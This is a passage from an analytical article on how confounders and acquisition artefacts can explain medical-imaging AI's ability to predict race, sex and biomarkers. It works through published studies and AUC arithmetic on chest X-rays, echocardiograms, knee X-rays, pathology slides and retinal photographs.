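The score was 0.90 or 0.91 with any one square blacked out, so the marker that technicians place in the corner of an X-ray cannot be the only cue. Gichoya and colleagues write that one ninth of the image was in most cases almost as good as all of it. That is fair for the top row, which covers roughly the neck and shoulders, but it overstates the results for the other six squares.

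The team also used software that outlines the lungs to test a network on the lungs alone and on everything except the lungs. For Black patients, it scored 0.74 on the lungs and 0.85 on the rest, compared with 0.94 on whole images. Because the network had trained on whole X-rays, part of each drop may come from its unfamiliarity with images that have regions removed. Even so, the area outside the lungs, which matters least for diagnosing lung disease, seems to hold more information about race than the lungs do.

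In these experiments, the score of a network trained from scratch on damaged images shows how much information about race remains, but not which information the original network used. If race is detectable in ten ways, removing any one of them will barely change the score, so each will look unimportant.

### Counting shades of grey

Gichoya and colleagues found that average brightness did not predict race (0.50). In *Ability of artificial intelligence to identify self-reported race in chest x-ray* (2023), Burns, Zaiman and colleagues used the full distribution of brightness instead of the average. For each of 298,827 frontal X-rays from three American academic centres and the Boston collection, they calculated the share of pixels at each of 255 shades of grey. A model given only these 255 numbers has no information about where anything is in the image.

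On average, Black patients' images had more pixels in the darker shades and fewer in a bright range that includes bone. Burns and colleagues report a best AUC of 0.77, from a model made of many decision trees that separated Black patients from all others. That number may be a misprint. Their table gives this model an accuracy of 68.5% and an AUC of 0.772, while a neural network on the same task has an accuracy of 77.0% and an AUC of 0.684. If the tree model's two figures were swapped by mistake, the two models' results are nearly identical. The next best AUC is 0.75, for separating Black patients from all others on images that one model of machine took at a single voltage.

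The shades of grey in an X-ray could indicate race because patients' bodies differ or because the machine's settings do. The voltage setting changes how well the beam passes through bone and soft tissue, and the exposure setting changes how much radiation reaches the detector. Burns and colleagues took images from a single model of machine, restricted both settings, and compared how well the two kinds of AI model told Black from White patients.

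| Restriction | AUC from grey counts | AUC from the whole image |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.65 | 0.99 |
| Same voltage | 0.74 | 0.99 |
| Similar exposure | 0.66 | 0.99 |
| Both | 0.62 | 0.99 |

The right-hand column is the strongest evidence that machine settings are not the main cue. In the one hospital system it covers, the network was no less accurate when the make of machine, the voltage and the exposure did not vary. The same kind of network predicted patients' body-mass index category with under 50% accuracy, so it is unlikely to have identified race through obesity. The grey counts are harder to interpret. They show that an image with no structure still contains some information about race. But Burns and colleagues acknowledge that the counts also reflect body build, and they do not know whether the full-image networks rely on them.

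### The view, the processing and missed diagnoses

X-rays differ in view as well as in voltage and exposure. A patient who can stand usually faces the detector, and the beam enters from behind. If a patient is too ill to get up, staff bring a portable machine to the bed and the beam enters from the front, which makes the heart look larger. A third view shows the chest from the side. The choice of view depends on how ill the patient is and which part of the hospital is treating them, and both can vary with race.

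Gichoya and colleagues argued that staff in Boston and Stanford imaged all patients in the same places and by the same processes, "presumably independently of race". Later evidence goes against this. Lotter (2024), in *Acquisition parameters influence AI recognition of race in chest x-rays*, found that the way hospitals take the images affects what networks predict about race. Sutariya and Petersen (2026), in *The Impact of Preprocessing Methods on Racial Encoding and Model Robustness*, describe the view (the angle of the X-ray) as one of the major contributors Lotter identified, so they removed all side views from their own data.

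*Underdiagnosis bias of artificial intelligence algorithms applied to chest radiographs* (Seyyed-Kalantari, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) defines underdiagnosis as falsely declaring a patient healthy. Chest X-ray models underdiagnose Black patients more often than White patients. Lotter also found that correcting for differences in image acquisition reduced this gap.

An invented example shows why such a correction can work. Suppose that a model catches 90% of sick patients who have bedside images but only 70% of those who have standing ones. In one group 60% of the sick have bedside images, and in another group 30% do. The model then misses 18% of the sick in the first group and 24% in the second, although it applies the same rule to everyone and does not detect which group a patient belongs to. If the hospital sets a separate cut-off for each view, so that the model catches 80% of the sick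 in both, it misses 20% in each group. The hospital can do this without knowing any patient's race, but lowering the cut-off for standing images causes more false alarms among them.

The patients' age and sex may also contribute. Bachina, Garin and colleagues (2023), in *Not So Black and White*, trained a network on Stanford X-rays to tell White from non-White patients, then tested it on Boston patients selected so that race correlated with sex or age. The AUC was about 0.93 at one extreme of this selection. It fell to 0.87 when every White patient was a woman and every non-White patient a man, and to 0.85 in the equivalent test for age. They conclude that confounders may be the main way networks predict race, as an earlier study had found for heart ultrasound videos. Their results support a weaker claim, because a model that mainly detected sex or age would have done much worse in these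 tests, and this one kept most of its accuracy.

### How much acquisition explains

Gichoya and colleagues state in their abstract that the detection of race is "not due to proxies or imaging-related surrogate covariates for race". This claim is stronger than their experiments support. The experiments show that none of the proxies the team measured is enough to explain the detection, and that the cue works at three hospitals. A practice common to all three could still produce the cue, such as imaging one group more often at the bedside. The article reports no test that holds the imaging view constant.

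But the opposite claim, that acquisition accounts for the result, has no better support. Nobody has brought a network that sees whole X-rays near chance by controlling for how staff took them. Burns and colleagues used only frontal images and controlled for the machine, voltage and exposure, and the AUC stayed at 0.99. However, their images included both standing and bedside views, and they did not control for the software that adjusts contrast after the exposure, so these differences could still contribute to the AUC.

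Sutariya and Petersen trained a network to detect disease, froze it, and tested how well a new final layer could recover race from its features. The AUC was 0.64 on Boston patients and 0.62 on Stanford patients. Banerjee and colleagues had done much the same with Boston data and obtained 0.86 for Black patients. It is impossible to say how much of the difference comes from using only frontal views, because Sutariya and Petersen also kept one image per patient, balanced diseases between the racial groups in the Boston test, and added Hispanic patients as a fourth category. Their figures also describe only what a disease model happens to encode about race, which may be far less than a network can learn when trained to predict race.

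They also tried cropping each image to a box around the lungs. On Stanford patients this lowered the AUC for race from 0.62 to 0.59 and left the accuracy of diagnosis almost unchanged, but on Boston patients it did not change the AUC for race. Blacking out everything except the lungs and a margin around them lowered the AUC for race at Stanford further, to 0.57, but made diagnosis noticeably less accurate. So the area around the lungs contributes some information about race, which fits the earlier result from the lung outlines, but it is not clear whether that information comes from anatomy or from how the image was framed.

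The performance probably comes partly from differences in how the images were acquired and partly from differences between bodies. The evidence does not show how much each contributes, and no one has described a cue that would account for an AUC of 0.97.

### Why accurate prediction does not make race biological

A computer's ability to detect race in an X-ray does not show that race is a fact of biology. The researchers supplied the three racial categories, and the AUC measures only how well the network's predictions match them. Gichoya and colleagues mention a model that could tell American from Chinese patients by their chest X-rays, and few people would infer from it that nationality is a biological kind. The bodies, hospitals and machines of the two countries differ in many ways, and any of these differences would be enough for a model to tell the patients apart.

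The same holds for race. People in different racial categories in the United States differ on average in diet, work, illness and medical care, all of which can alter the body, and their X-rays may be taken differently. They also differ somewhat in ancestry, and some of what the networks detect may well be inherited. Even if all of it were inherited, this would show only that the categories correlate with ancestry among patients of American hospitals, not that the categories on a hospital form are natural divisions between people.

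Geneticists have found more variation within races than between them, and Gichoya and colleagues cite this as a reason to treat race as mainly social. This finding is compatible with an AUC of 0.97, because a model can combine many traits on which the groups overlap almost completely. In the calculation with two hundred weak traits, two equally large groups differ by 0.2 standard deviations on each trait, so about 99% of the variation in each trait lies within the groups. A model that combines all two hundred traits still ranks a random pair correctly 98% of the time.

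## Testing for confounders with data alone

Researchers can test whether a confounder explains a model's accuracy without knowing what cue the model uses. They train models on different selections of patients, or on different information about the same patients, and compare the scores. Duffy, Clarke and colleagues (2022) did this with echocardiograms (ultrasound videos of the heart) in *Confounders mediate AI prediction of demographics in medical imaging*. The measurements cardiologists usually take from these videos differ very little between racial groups.

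The team trained a network on videos from Stanford, which supplied one video per patient for 99,909 patients. They tested it on other Stanford patients and on patients at Cedars-Sinai, a hospital in Los Angeles.

| Prediction | Stanford | Cedars-Sinai |
|---|---|---|
| Sex (AUC) | 0.93 | 0.85 |
| Black or not (AUC) | 0.74 | 0.71 |
| Asian or not (AUC) | 0.73 | 0.66 |
| White or not (AUC) | 0.71 | 0.63 |
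| Age (average error) | 7.4 years | 9.3 years |

These AUCs for race are far below the 0.97 that networks reach on chest X-rays. A second network, trained on Cedars-Sinai videos of the same view of the heart, did worse still, with AUCs between 0.54 and 0.60 for race and 0.84 for sex. Ordinary differences between groups of patients could produce scores this low.

### Predicting the target without the image

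The simplest test is to give a model only the facts already on record, without the image, and measure how well it predicts the target. Duffy and colleagues used logistic regression, which turns a weighted sum of inputs into a probability, to tell White patients from all others based on 17 items from the medical record, such as high blood pressure, diabetes and past smoking. Some of these items differ a good deal between groups. For example, the patient had chronic kidney disease in 41% of the recordings from Black patients and 25% of those from White patients.

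The regression reached an AUC of 0.62, slightly better than the video network's 0.59. It isn't clear which variables the regression used, since the results section lists only the diagnoses but the methods section also lists age and sex.

An equal AUC shows that the differences in illness are large enough to explain the network's score if the network can detect them. Many of these illnesses leave known signs in the heart. But an equal AUC does not show that the network relied on the same illnesses, because two models can have the same AUC and rank patients quite differently.

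The comparison also uses the weaker version of the network. When the team combined the network's predictions from four views of the heart, the AUC rose to 0.71 for White patients and 0.72 for Black patients, well above the regression. The extra accuracy may still come from illness, because the record lists heart failure only as present or absent. The disease labels for X-rays have the same weakness. A test on recorded facts therefore shows only the minimum that confounders can explain.

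### How much one confounder can contribute

At Cedars-Sinai, men made up 58.5% of the White patients and 54.1% of the Black patients. A network that detects sex could use this difference to predict race, and we can calculate how accurate those predictions would be.

Suppose a model detects only sex, with an AUC of $a$, and men make up a share $p$ of group 1 and a share $q$ of group 2. We draw one patient at random from each group and check which gets the higher score for "male".

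| Pair drawn | How often | Chance that the group 1 patient scores higher |
|---|---|---|
| Man from group 1, woman from group 2 | $p(1-q)$ | $a$ |
| Woman from group 1, man from group 2 | $(1-p)q$ | $1-a$ |
| Two men or two women | all other pairs | $\tfrac12$ |

The AUC for telling group 1 from group 2 is the average of the last column, weighted by the middle one. Pairs of the same sex contribute nothing above one half, so

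$$\mathrm{AUC}=\tfrac12+p(1-q)\left(a-\tfrac12\right)-(1-p)q\left(a-\tfrac12\right)=\tfrac12+(p-q)\left(a-\tfrac12\right)$$

With perfect detection ($a=1$), this becomes the yes-or-no trait formula that ruled out smoking as an explanation for sex prediction from the retina. It assumes that men's scores and women's scores each have the same distribution in both groups, and that the test patients have the same shares $p$ and $q$.

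With the real shares, $p-q$ is 0.044. A model that detected sex perfectly would have an AUC for race of 0.5 + 0.044 × 0.5, or about 0.52. With the network's actual AUC for sex, 0.84, the AUC for race would be 0.515. For sex alone to produce an AUC for race of 0.60 at that AUC for sex, the shares of men in the two groups would have to differ by about 29 percentage points.

A confounder matters only if it varies with the target ($p-q \neq 0$) and the image reveals it ($a-\tfrac12 \neq 0$). Koback, Hill and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic shortcutting in medical image analysis*, checked both conditions for a large collection of knee X-rays. Their network was over 95% accurate at identifying the clinical centre where an X-ray was taken, and patients' characteristics and outcomes varied significantly between centres. The centre could therefore serve as a shortcut for predicting how a patient's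 knee would fare, although the check does not show that any particular model uses it.

### Varying a confounder on purpose

Duffy and colleagues next created the imbalance themselves by selecting patients so that sex and race were correlated to a chosen degree. At a setting of 0.5, half of the White patients and half of the others were men. At 0.8, 80% of the White patients were men and 80% of the others were women. At 1.0, all the White patients were men and all the others were women. They repeated this with age, divided at 65. The network, the training procedure and the number of training examples stayed the same, so only the make-up of the data changed.

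The AUC for race ranged from 0.53 to 0.85 and rose with the imbalance. At the greatest imbalance, it approached the network's AUC for the confounder, which was 0.84 for sex and 0.85 for age. This matches the formula, which for $a=0.85$ gives an AUC for race of 0.5 + 1 × 0.35 = 0.85 when the groups are completely separate ($p=1$, $q=0$) and 0.5 + 0.6 × 0.35 = 0.71 at the 0.8 setting.

The team describes the imbalance as a property of the training data, but they must have selected the test patients in the same way. A model that detects only sex would have an AUC for race of about 0.515 on patients with the hospital's real mix of men and women, no matter how unbalanced its training data was. It could reach 0.84 only if sex and race were also correlated in the test data.

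This experiment shows that a network will use sex or age in place of race when doing so helps it fit the training data, but not how much this happened with the original data. When the team balanced the sexes in the training set, the AUC for White patients fell only from 0.59 to 0.57. They conclude that race prediction "could be mostly attributable to bias in training data", but that conclusion depends on many other confounders, most of which they did not vary.

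The same kind of experiment works for an acquisition artefact. Howard, Dolezal and colleagues (2021), in *The impact of site-specific digital histology signatures on deep learning model accuracy*, used slides of thin tumour slices, stained and scanned, from a single hospital. They trained a network to pick out 23 slides chosen at random from a group of 69, so there was no real difference to find. They added an artificial staining flaw to some or all of the 23. When all 23 had it, the AUC was 1.00, and it never fell below 0.934 after the team applied the standard software that laboratories use to even out stain colours. Correcting the visible part of an artefact evidently leaves much of it detectable by a network.

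### Many weak confounders together

These tests mostly check one confounder at a time. Ruling out each one separately does not rule out their combined effect, as the calculation with two hundred weak traits showed for X-rays. That formula can be rewritten in terms of $A$, the AUC of a single cue.

Adding up $n$ independent cues of equal strength multiplies the gap between the group averages by $n$ but the spread only by $\sqrt n$. With $\Phi^{-1}$ for the reverse of $\Phi$, the AUC of the total is

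$$\mathrm{AUC}_n=\Phi\!\left(\sqrt n\;\Phi^{-1}(A)\right)$$

For $A=0.60$, $\Phi^{-1}(A)$ is 0.253. An AUC of 0.97 requires the bracket to equal 1.881, which is 7.42 times as large. Since 7.42 squared is about 55, it takes about 55 independent cues with an AUC of 0.60 to reach 0.97.

Independence is a strong assumption, though, because high blood pressure, diabetes, kidney disease and obesity tend to occur in the same people. If every pair of cues has a correlation of $r$ within each group, the $n$ under the square root becomes $n/(1+(n-1)r)$, which cannot exceed $1/r$. The table shows the effect of a correlation of only 0.1.

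| Number of cues | AUC, independent | AUC, correlation 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| 5 | 0.71 | 0.68 |
| 10 | 0.79 | 0.72 |
| 20 | 0.87 | 0.75 |
| 55 | 0.97 | 0.77 |
| Unlimited | 1.00 | 0.79 |

A long list of weak confounders therefore does not necessarily add up to 0.97. A model using illnesses that cluster in the same patients would probably level off well short of that. One using unrelated cues, some from the body and some from the hospital's equipment, could score higher. The direct test is to put every recorded confounder into one model. Gichoya's team did this for age, sex, disease and body build and reached 0.65, but the test cannot include cues that no one has measured.

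The same arithmetic applies to the other half of Duffy's experiment, in which the team varied the racial balance while training the network to predict sex and age. The AUC stayed between 0.81 and 0.83 for sex and between 0.80 and 0.84 for age, and the team infers that race adds little or no signal. For independent cues of unequal strength, the squares of $\Phi^{-1}(A)$ add up. A cue for race with an AUC of 0.60, combined with a cue for sex at 0.84, would therefore raise the AUC for sex to only about 0.85, even if race and sex were perfectly correlated. The nearly flat result confirms that the network detects race much less well than sex, but it would look about the same whether the network had a weak cue for race or none.

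### Incremental value

If an image model's score only approximates facts already on record, adding it to those facts should not make predictions more accurate. To measure the score's incremental value, a researcher fits one model on the known facts and another on the same facts plus the score, then compares them on new patients. In one such comparison, adding the score from retinal photographs raised the AUC for heart risk from 0.72 to 0.73.

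Gains this small are common outside imaging too. An abstract from the Peer Review Congress used data from biobanks, which store samples and health records from many people, to compare two kinds of model for 607 diseases. One used only demographic data, and the other added "omics", large-scale measurements of genes, proteins and similar molecules. For most of the diseases, the average AUCs differed by no more than 10%.

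A small gain does not always mean that the new information is worthless. An independent cue with an AUC of 0.60 is 0.10 better than chance on its own. Added to a baseline of 0.75, it gives 0.764 by the rule for unequal cues, so it appears to add only 0.014, because AUC rises more slowly as it gets higher. A test with few patients would probably miss a gain that small.

A large gain can also be misleading. In the example of two clinics with different cameras, age and blood pressure would not reveal which camera was used, so adding a model that detects only the camera would improve the prediction of sex considerably. Incremental value measures how much a prediction adds to what is already known in a particular dataset. An unrecorded artefact can therefore increase it, as can finer detail about a fact that is recorded only coarsely, as with the wide QRISK3 bands.

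### Matching and stratifying

A researcher can also hold a confounder constant. Matching means selecting patients so that the confounder has the same distribution in both groups, as Duffy and colleagues did when they balanced the sexes. Stratifying means dividing the patients by the confounder and measuring the AUC within each subgroup. A model that relies entirely on the confounder will score 0.5 in each subgroup, because the confounder doesn't vary there.

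Stratifying has been particularly informative for cancer biomarkers, molecular features of a tumour that help doctors choose a treatment. Laboratories normally measure them with genetic or chemical tests, but many groups have trained networks to predict them from ordinary stained slides, where pathologists cannot see most of them directly. Muhammad Dawood, Fayyaz Minhas and others tested such models on breast, colorectal, lung and endometrial cancers (University of Warwick, *AI cancer tools risk “shortcut learning” rather than detecting true biology*), using data from 8,221 patients (The Pathologist, *Are AI Models Cheating in Biomarker Predictions?*, 2026).

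Their main example is the BRAF gene in colorectal cancer. BRAF mutations often occur in tumours with microsatellite instability (MSI), in which errors build up in short repetitive stretches of DNA, so a model can predict BRAF mutations by detecting MSI. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 150 of 1,000 tumours have MSI, and that BRAF is mutated in 40% of those and 4% of the rest. That makes 60 mutated tumours with MSI and 34 without it. MSI is then present in 64% of the mutated tumours and 10% of the others, and a model that detects MSI perfectly but nothing else has an AUC for BRAF of 0.5 + 0.54 × 0.5 = 0.77. Its AUC is 0.5 both among tumours with MSI and among those without it.

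In the Warwick study, accuracy fell substantially when the team tested models within groups such as tumours with MSI or high-grade breast cancers. Pathologists already grade tumours by how abnormal they look, and grade alone was about 75% accurate on certain tasks, against just over 80% for the models. The ASCO Post's *Research Suggests AI Pathology Models May Take Unreliable 'Shortcuts'* quotes the team's warning that confusing MSI with BRAF "would misguide treatment selection".

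But a fall in performance within groups does not prove that the model uses a shortcut. The Pathologist describes the team's ideal model as one that predicts a biomarker only from that biomarker's own effects on the tissue. If a mutation makes a tumour grow in a more disordered way, a higher grade is one of its effects. Comparing only tumours of the same grade then removes part of the genuine signal along with the confounding. This objection is weaker for BRAF and MSI, because the hospital needs to know each one separately.

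Stratifying also leaves fewer patients in each comparison, perhaps only a handful when a mutation is rare. Like the tests on recorded facts, stratifying can control only for what someone has measured.

### Negative controls

A negative control can test for confounders without a list of them. The researcher keeps the images and the training procedure but replaces the target with something the images should not reveal. Any score above 0.5 must then come from confounders, and the score is a rough measure of how well a model can do from confounders alone in that collection.

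In *The risk of shortcutting in deep learning algorithms for medical imaging research*, Hill, Koback and Schilling (2024) trained models to predict from knee X-rays whether patients avoided refried beans and whether they avoided beer. The X-rays came from the Osteoarthritis Initiative, a large American study of knee disease, and numbered more than 25,000, according to Popular Science's *AI thought knee X-rays could tell if you drink beer*. Health Imaging's *How AI 'cheating' could impact algorithm reliability* reports that a small standard network reached AUCs of 0.63 for beans and 0.73 for beer. It describes the targets as frequent consumption, but Dartmouth Health's *AI thought X-rays of your knees show if you drink beer*, from the researchers' own institution, describes them as abstention.

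The networks could detect the clinical site, the manufacturer of the X-ray machine and the year of the X-ray. Removing these differences helped only marginally. Hill told Dartmouth Health that when the team prevented a network from learning one of these cues, it learned another that it had previously ignored. Gichoya's team met the same difficulty when they removed parts of the X-ray and the AUC for race barely changed. According to Health Imaging, Hill's team noted that a model's ability to detect a variable does not mean that it does so when trained for another task.

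Anyone who reports an AUC of 0.70 for a new trait in these X-rays has to explain why that result is better evidence than the AUC of 0.73 for beer drinking. An AUC of 0.97 would be much harder to dismiss.

The control is imperfect because beer drinking is related to traits that a knee may well reveal. Men drink more beer than women on average, and their knees are larger. If sex were the only cue, the formula would require the share of men to differ by 46 percentage points between people who drink beer and people who avoid it. That seems too large a gap, so sex is unlikely to be the whole explanation, but it could contribute, along with age, body weight and the clinic. The 0.73 therefore reflects both proxies and artefacts, and we can't tell from it how much each contributes.

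A negative control also needs to be confounded in the same way as the real target. Suppose that beer drinking varies between cities but not between the machines within a hospital, while the target disease varies between machines because staff send the sickest patients to one of them. Testing whether a model can predict beer drinking would then not reveal that shortcut. Testing several unrelated targets gives a better idea of the range of shortcuts available.

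Randomly shuffling the labels, as Delavari's team did in its work on the retina, does not test for confounding. It breaks every link between image and label, including links caused by confounders, so the score would be 0.5 however badly the data were confounded.

Shuffling within each clinic is more useful here. In the two-clinic example, if the sex labels are shuffled only among patients of the same clinic, each clinic keeps its share of men, but the labels are no longer matched to individual eyes. A network trained on these labels can still reach 0.80 by detecting the camera. The network trained on the true labels has found something beyond the camera only if it scores higher. This control needs only a record of where each image came from, and it accounts for all differences between the clinics, including those nobody has listed.

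### External validation

A confounder specific to one hospital should no longer help a model make predictions at another. The standard cautionary example is *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia* (Zech, Badgeley and colleagues, 2018), which used 158,323 chest X-rays from three hospital systems to test how well models transfer between them. A later review, *AI pitfalls and what not to do* (Gichoya, Thomas and colleagues, 2023), summarises the finding as models predicting pneumonia by learning where the X-ray was taken, and mentions the same fault in COVID-19 models. *Deep learning predicts hip fracture using confounding patient and healthcare variables* (Badgeley, Zech and colleagues, 2019) found a related problem in hip fracture models.

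Many products had not passed even this test. The review cites a count of 151 imaging products that the American regulator, the FDA, had cleared by November 2021. Only 34% had been validated at more than one institution, with the institutions named.

Howard and colleagues measured how much accuracy depends on the hospital, using the Cancer Genome Atlas, a public collection of tumour slides from many hospitals. Their networks identified the hospital that supplied a slide with an average AUC of 0.964 to 0.998, depending on the cancer. A network given patients' clinical characteristics instead of slides averaged 0.623. The slide networks therefore seem to recognise hospitals mostly by how they prepare, stain and scan tissue, and not by differences between their patients.

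Researchers working with such a collection often use cross-validation. They divide the slides into, for example, three parts, train on two, test on the third, and repeat until each part has served as the test. Slides from one hospital usually end up in all three parts, so a model can learn a hospital's staining in training and use it to score better on the test. Howard and colleagues compared this with a version that keeps all of a hospital's slides in one part.

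| Result | Number of features |
|---|---|
| Predictable with ordinary cross-validation | 56 |
| Lower AUC with hospitals kept apart | 51 |
| No longer reliably detectable with hospitals kept apart | 20 |

The AUC fell by 0.069 on average. For genetic ancestry in breast cancer, it fell from 0.798 to 0.507, so nearly all of that result had come from differences between hospitals, which serve different populations. Some of the mutations were rare, and the team acknowledges that chance may explain part of the drop for those.

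Predictions of BRAF and MSI in colorectal cancer kept most of their accuracy in this test, and earlier models for both had held up on patients from other institutions. The review *Next-Generation Biomarkers and Artificial Intelligence in Colorectal Cancer* describes the prediction of both as "clinical-grade" and cites a pooled AUC of 0.94 for MSI across 30 studies. Yet the Warwick team found that models predicted BRAF partly by detecting MSI. Keeping hospitals apart removes differences in staining but not this association, because the way these tumours develop makes BRAF mutations and MSI occur together at every hospital.

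The formula shows why. A model's AUC at a new hospital depends on $p-q$ and $a$ at that hospital. If the confounder varies with the target there as it did in the training data, and the image reveals it equally well, the AUC will be the same. A moderate difference in AUC may not raise suspicion either, because most researchers would take it for ordinary variation between hospitals. For example, *Assessing genotype–phenotype correlations in colorectal cancer with deep learning* found MSI in 7% to 35% of tumours, depending on the group of patients. With the invented BRAF rates from before, a model that detects only MSI would have an AUC for BRAF of 0.69 if 7% of tumours had MSI and 0.80 if 35% did.

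Medical practice can produce the same effect as biology. Suppose that staff at two hospitals take bedside X-rays of 60% of the patients in one racial group and 30% in another. A model that detects only whether an X-ray was taken at the bedside will have an AUC of 0.65 for race at both hospitals. Duffy and colleagues recognise the problem in their own work. Stanford and Cedars-Sinai mainly used the same make and model of ultrasound machine, so videos from both may show things that videos from another machine would not.

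A fall in accuracy at a new hospital is also ambiguous, but comparing the falls for two targets helps to interpret it. Duffy and colleagues write that race prediction "did not generalize well across institutions". Their network's AUC for Black patients fell from 0.74 to 0.71, which keeps 88% of its margin above chance. For sex it fell from 0.93 to 0.85, which keeps 81%. The network kept less for Asian patients (70%) and White patients (62%). Nobody would conclude from the loss for sex that the heart holds no information about sex, so the loss for race is also weak evidence of a shortcut.

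The test is more revealing at a hospital where the confounder is reversed. If a third hospital took bedside X-rays of the second group more often, in the same proportions, the model that detects only the view would have an AUC of 0.35 there, and the shortcut would be obvious. Howard and colleagues found a natural case of this at the University of Chicago, the only hospital in the breast cancer collection where most patients had African ancestry. The test included 20 of its patients, 17 of African and 3 of European ancestry. A network trained partly on other Chicago slides wrongly assigned African ancestry to tissue from the European patients more often than one trained without any Chicago slides.

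## Turning the model's cue into something people can see

Tests on the data alone can show that a confounder is strong enough to explain a model's accuracy, but they do not show what the cue is. A cue that people can describe is much easier to check, because researchers can measure it in new patients, or photograph the same eye with two cameras and see whether it changes.

### What a saliency map leaves out

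Most attempts start with a saliency map, which shows how much the network's score for one answer, say "male", would change if each part of the image changed slightly. Delavari and colleagues multiplied a coarse map, calculated at the network's last image-processing layer, by a fine one that traces the score back to individual pixels. This keeps only the fine details in regions the coarse map marks as important.

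*Visual concept ranking uncovers medical shortcuts used by large multimodal models* (Janizek, Xu and colleagues, 2026) points out that some cues, such as the overall brightness of a picture, have no location. Even when a map highlights a single object, it does not show which characteristic of the object matters. In the Google study, the maps for predictions of sex highlighted the optic disc in 78% of the samples and the blood vessels in 71%. These are the most conspicuous structures in any retinal photograph, so the maps narrowed the search very little.

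People can easily read too much into a map. In *AI-Assisted identification of sex-specific patterns in diabetic retinopathy using retinal fundus images*, Delavari's group trained two networks to predict sex from 2,967 photographs of eyes damaged by diabetes. They matched the men and women for age, ethnicity, blood sugar and severity of damage. The networks reached AUCs of 0.72 and 0.75. The maps highlighted the macula, the central area of the retina, in women, and the optic disc and outer vessels in men. In healthy eyes, the maps had looked much the same for both sexes.

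The group suggests that women with diabetic eye disease may be at higher risk of swelling in the macula. But such maps mainly mark what raised the score for the predicted sex. A single difference in the macula could therefore appear in the women's maps but not the men's, even if the network relied on it for both. The group cautions that the maps do not establish which features or lesions the model uses.

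### From visualisations to tested features

In their study of healthy eyes, Delavari and colleagues used visualisations only as a source of ideas, which they tested on other photographs. Besides saliency maps, they used feature visualisation, in which software starts from a real photograph, keeps the network fixed, and changes the pixels step by step to raise the score for "male" or "female". Photographs pushed towards "male" gained thick, tube-like structures resembling vessels, and their optic discs became sharper. In photographs pushed towards "female", the disc faded.

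The team listed 14 differences that these pictures suggested, such as more vessel branches in men. They measured all 14 in 100 photographs that the network had not been trained on. Fourteen independent tests at the usual 5% threshold would produce at least one false positive about half the time, so they retested the nine successful hypotheses on another 400 photographs and corrected for the number of tests. Five passed. The table gives the differences between men and women in standard deviations. A minus sign means that the difference was in the opposite direction from the prediction.

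| Predicted difference in men's eyes | First 100 images | Next 400 images | Confirmed |
|---|---|---|---|
| More vessel branches | 1.07 | 0.27 | yes |
| More nodes, where branches meet or end | 0.98 | 0.30 | yes |
| Greater total vessel length | 0.79 | 0.21 | yes |
| More vessel cover in the upper temporal quarter | 0.61 | 0.19 | yes |
| Darker ring around the optic disc | 0.35 | 0.24 | yes |
| Larger optic disc | 0.71 | 0.12 | no |
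| More vessel cover overall | 0.59 | 0.01 | no |
| Smaller vessel-free zone at the fovea | 0.55 | −0.02 | no |
| More vessel cover in the lower temporal quarter | 0.51 | −0.05 | no |

Every difference shrank in the second set, as usually happens when researchers select the largest effects from a small sample, because some of those effects are large by luck. Without the second set, the team would have announced a difference in optic disc size that was mostly noise.

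The evidence for the five confirmed features is uneven. The reported p-values match one-sided tests, which look for a difference only in the predicted direction. That is defensible because the team stated the directions in advance. With the more usual two-sided tests, vessel length and cover in the upper temporal quarter would have missed the threshold, with adjusted p-values of about 0.09 and 0.10. The results also list a tenth difference with a p-value below 0.05 in the first set, vessel cover in the macula, which does not appear in the retest. The same Vancouver hospital supplied both sets and some of the network's training photographs, so the retest was not external validation.

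The retest shows that men's and women's eyes differ in these ways, at least at that hospital, but not that the network relies on these differences. Testing that would require altering only the vessels in a photograph and seeing whether the network's score changed.

### Teaching the features to people

The 26 ophthalmologists and 31 novices then watched a short presentation about the new features and practised on 50 pairs of photographs, with feedback after each. During practice the ophthalmologists scored 74% and the novices 80%. On the final test, which gave no feedback, both groups scored about 66%. Experience with retinal photographs gave no advantage. Delavari and colleagues compare this to sexing day-old chicks, which seemed to require long experience until researchers taught novices one distinguishing feature and they did as well as the professionals.

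No group practised with feedback without first learning about the features, so it is unclear how much the descriptions helped. Practice may have contributed, because people scored higher than the features alone would predict. By the formula for weak traits, the number of nodes ($d=0.30$) would rank a random pair correctly 58% of the time. All five features together would reach about 65% if they varied independently, but branches, nodes and total length measure nearly the same thing, so people who used only these features should have scored somewhat below 65%. They may have learned something else from the practice pairs, or the photographs in the test may have differed more than those in the retest.

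The trained people did about as well as the team's own network, which had AUCs of 0.66 and 0.73. Delavari and colleagues consider this consistent with people having learned everything the network could teach them. But people could score as well as the network while judging different pairs correctly. Comparing which pairs each got wrong would have been a better test, but the article doesn't report this.

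### Measuring the retina by hand

Takehiro Yamashita's group in Japan started from features that ophthalmologists already knew. They measured the angles of the main vessels, the shape of the optic disc, and the colour of the retina around the disc and at the fovea. To predict sex, they combined these measurements in a ridge regression, a weighted sum with a penalty on large weights that makes it less likely to fit noise. *Three-year changes in sex judgment using color fundus parameters* (Yamashita, Asaoka and colleagues, 2023) reports an AUC of 0.78 for 112 young adults. In women, the optic disc was more oval, the upper temporal artery ran closer to the fovea, and the retina looked greener and bluer.

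Delavari and colleagues object that the group tested about 40 measurements on one dataset without correcting for the number of tests. This weakens the case for any single difference, but it matters much less for the AUC, because the group predicted the person's sex from each eye with a model fitted to all the other eyes. The other objection is harder to answer. Clinicians chose the measurements, so nobody knows whether a network uses the same ones.

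The 2023 study followed 109 children at one school for three years and photographed them every year. The AUC for predicting sex was 0.56 at age 8.5, 0.46 at 9.5, 0.66 at 10.5 and 0.73 at 11.5. With so few children, the first two figures are indistinguishable from chance. The later rise coincides with the start of puberty, which suggests the cue is biological. A difference in how staff photographed boys and girls could explain the result only if it appeared when the children were about ten.

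A larger project used photographs from Kumejima, a Japanese island where researchers had invited every resident aged 40 or over for an eye examination. They measured 42 features in 1,653 healthy eyes and combined them into a "fundus sex index" between 0 (masculine) and 1 (feminine). Men averaged 0.35 and women 0.64, but the two groups overlapped considerably. The articles report an accuracy of 80.4%, but that figure is probably an AUC, since averages and spreads like these imply an AUC of about 0.81 and an accuracy nearer 74%.

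In *Relationship between fundus sex index obtained using color fundus parameters*, Yamashita, Asaoka and colleagues (2024) asked whether the fundus sex index is related to other physical differences between the sexes.

| Correlation of the sex index with | Everyone | Men only | Women only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Height | −0.40 | 0.01 | −0.04 |
| Length of the eye | −0.23 | −0.12 | −0.13 |

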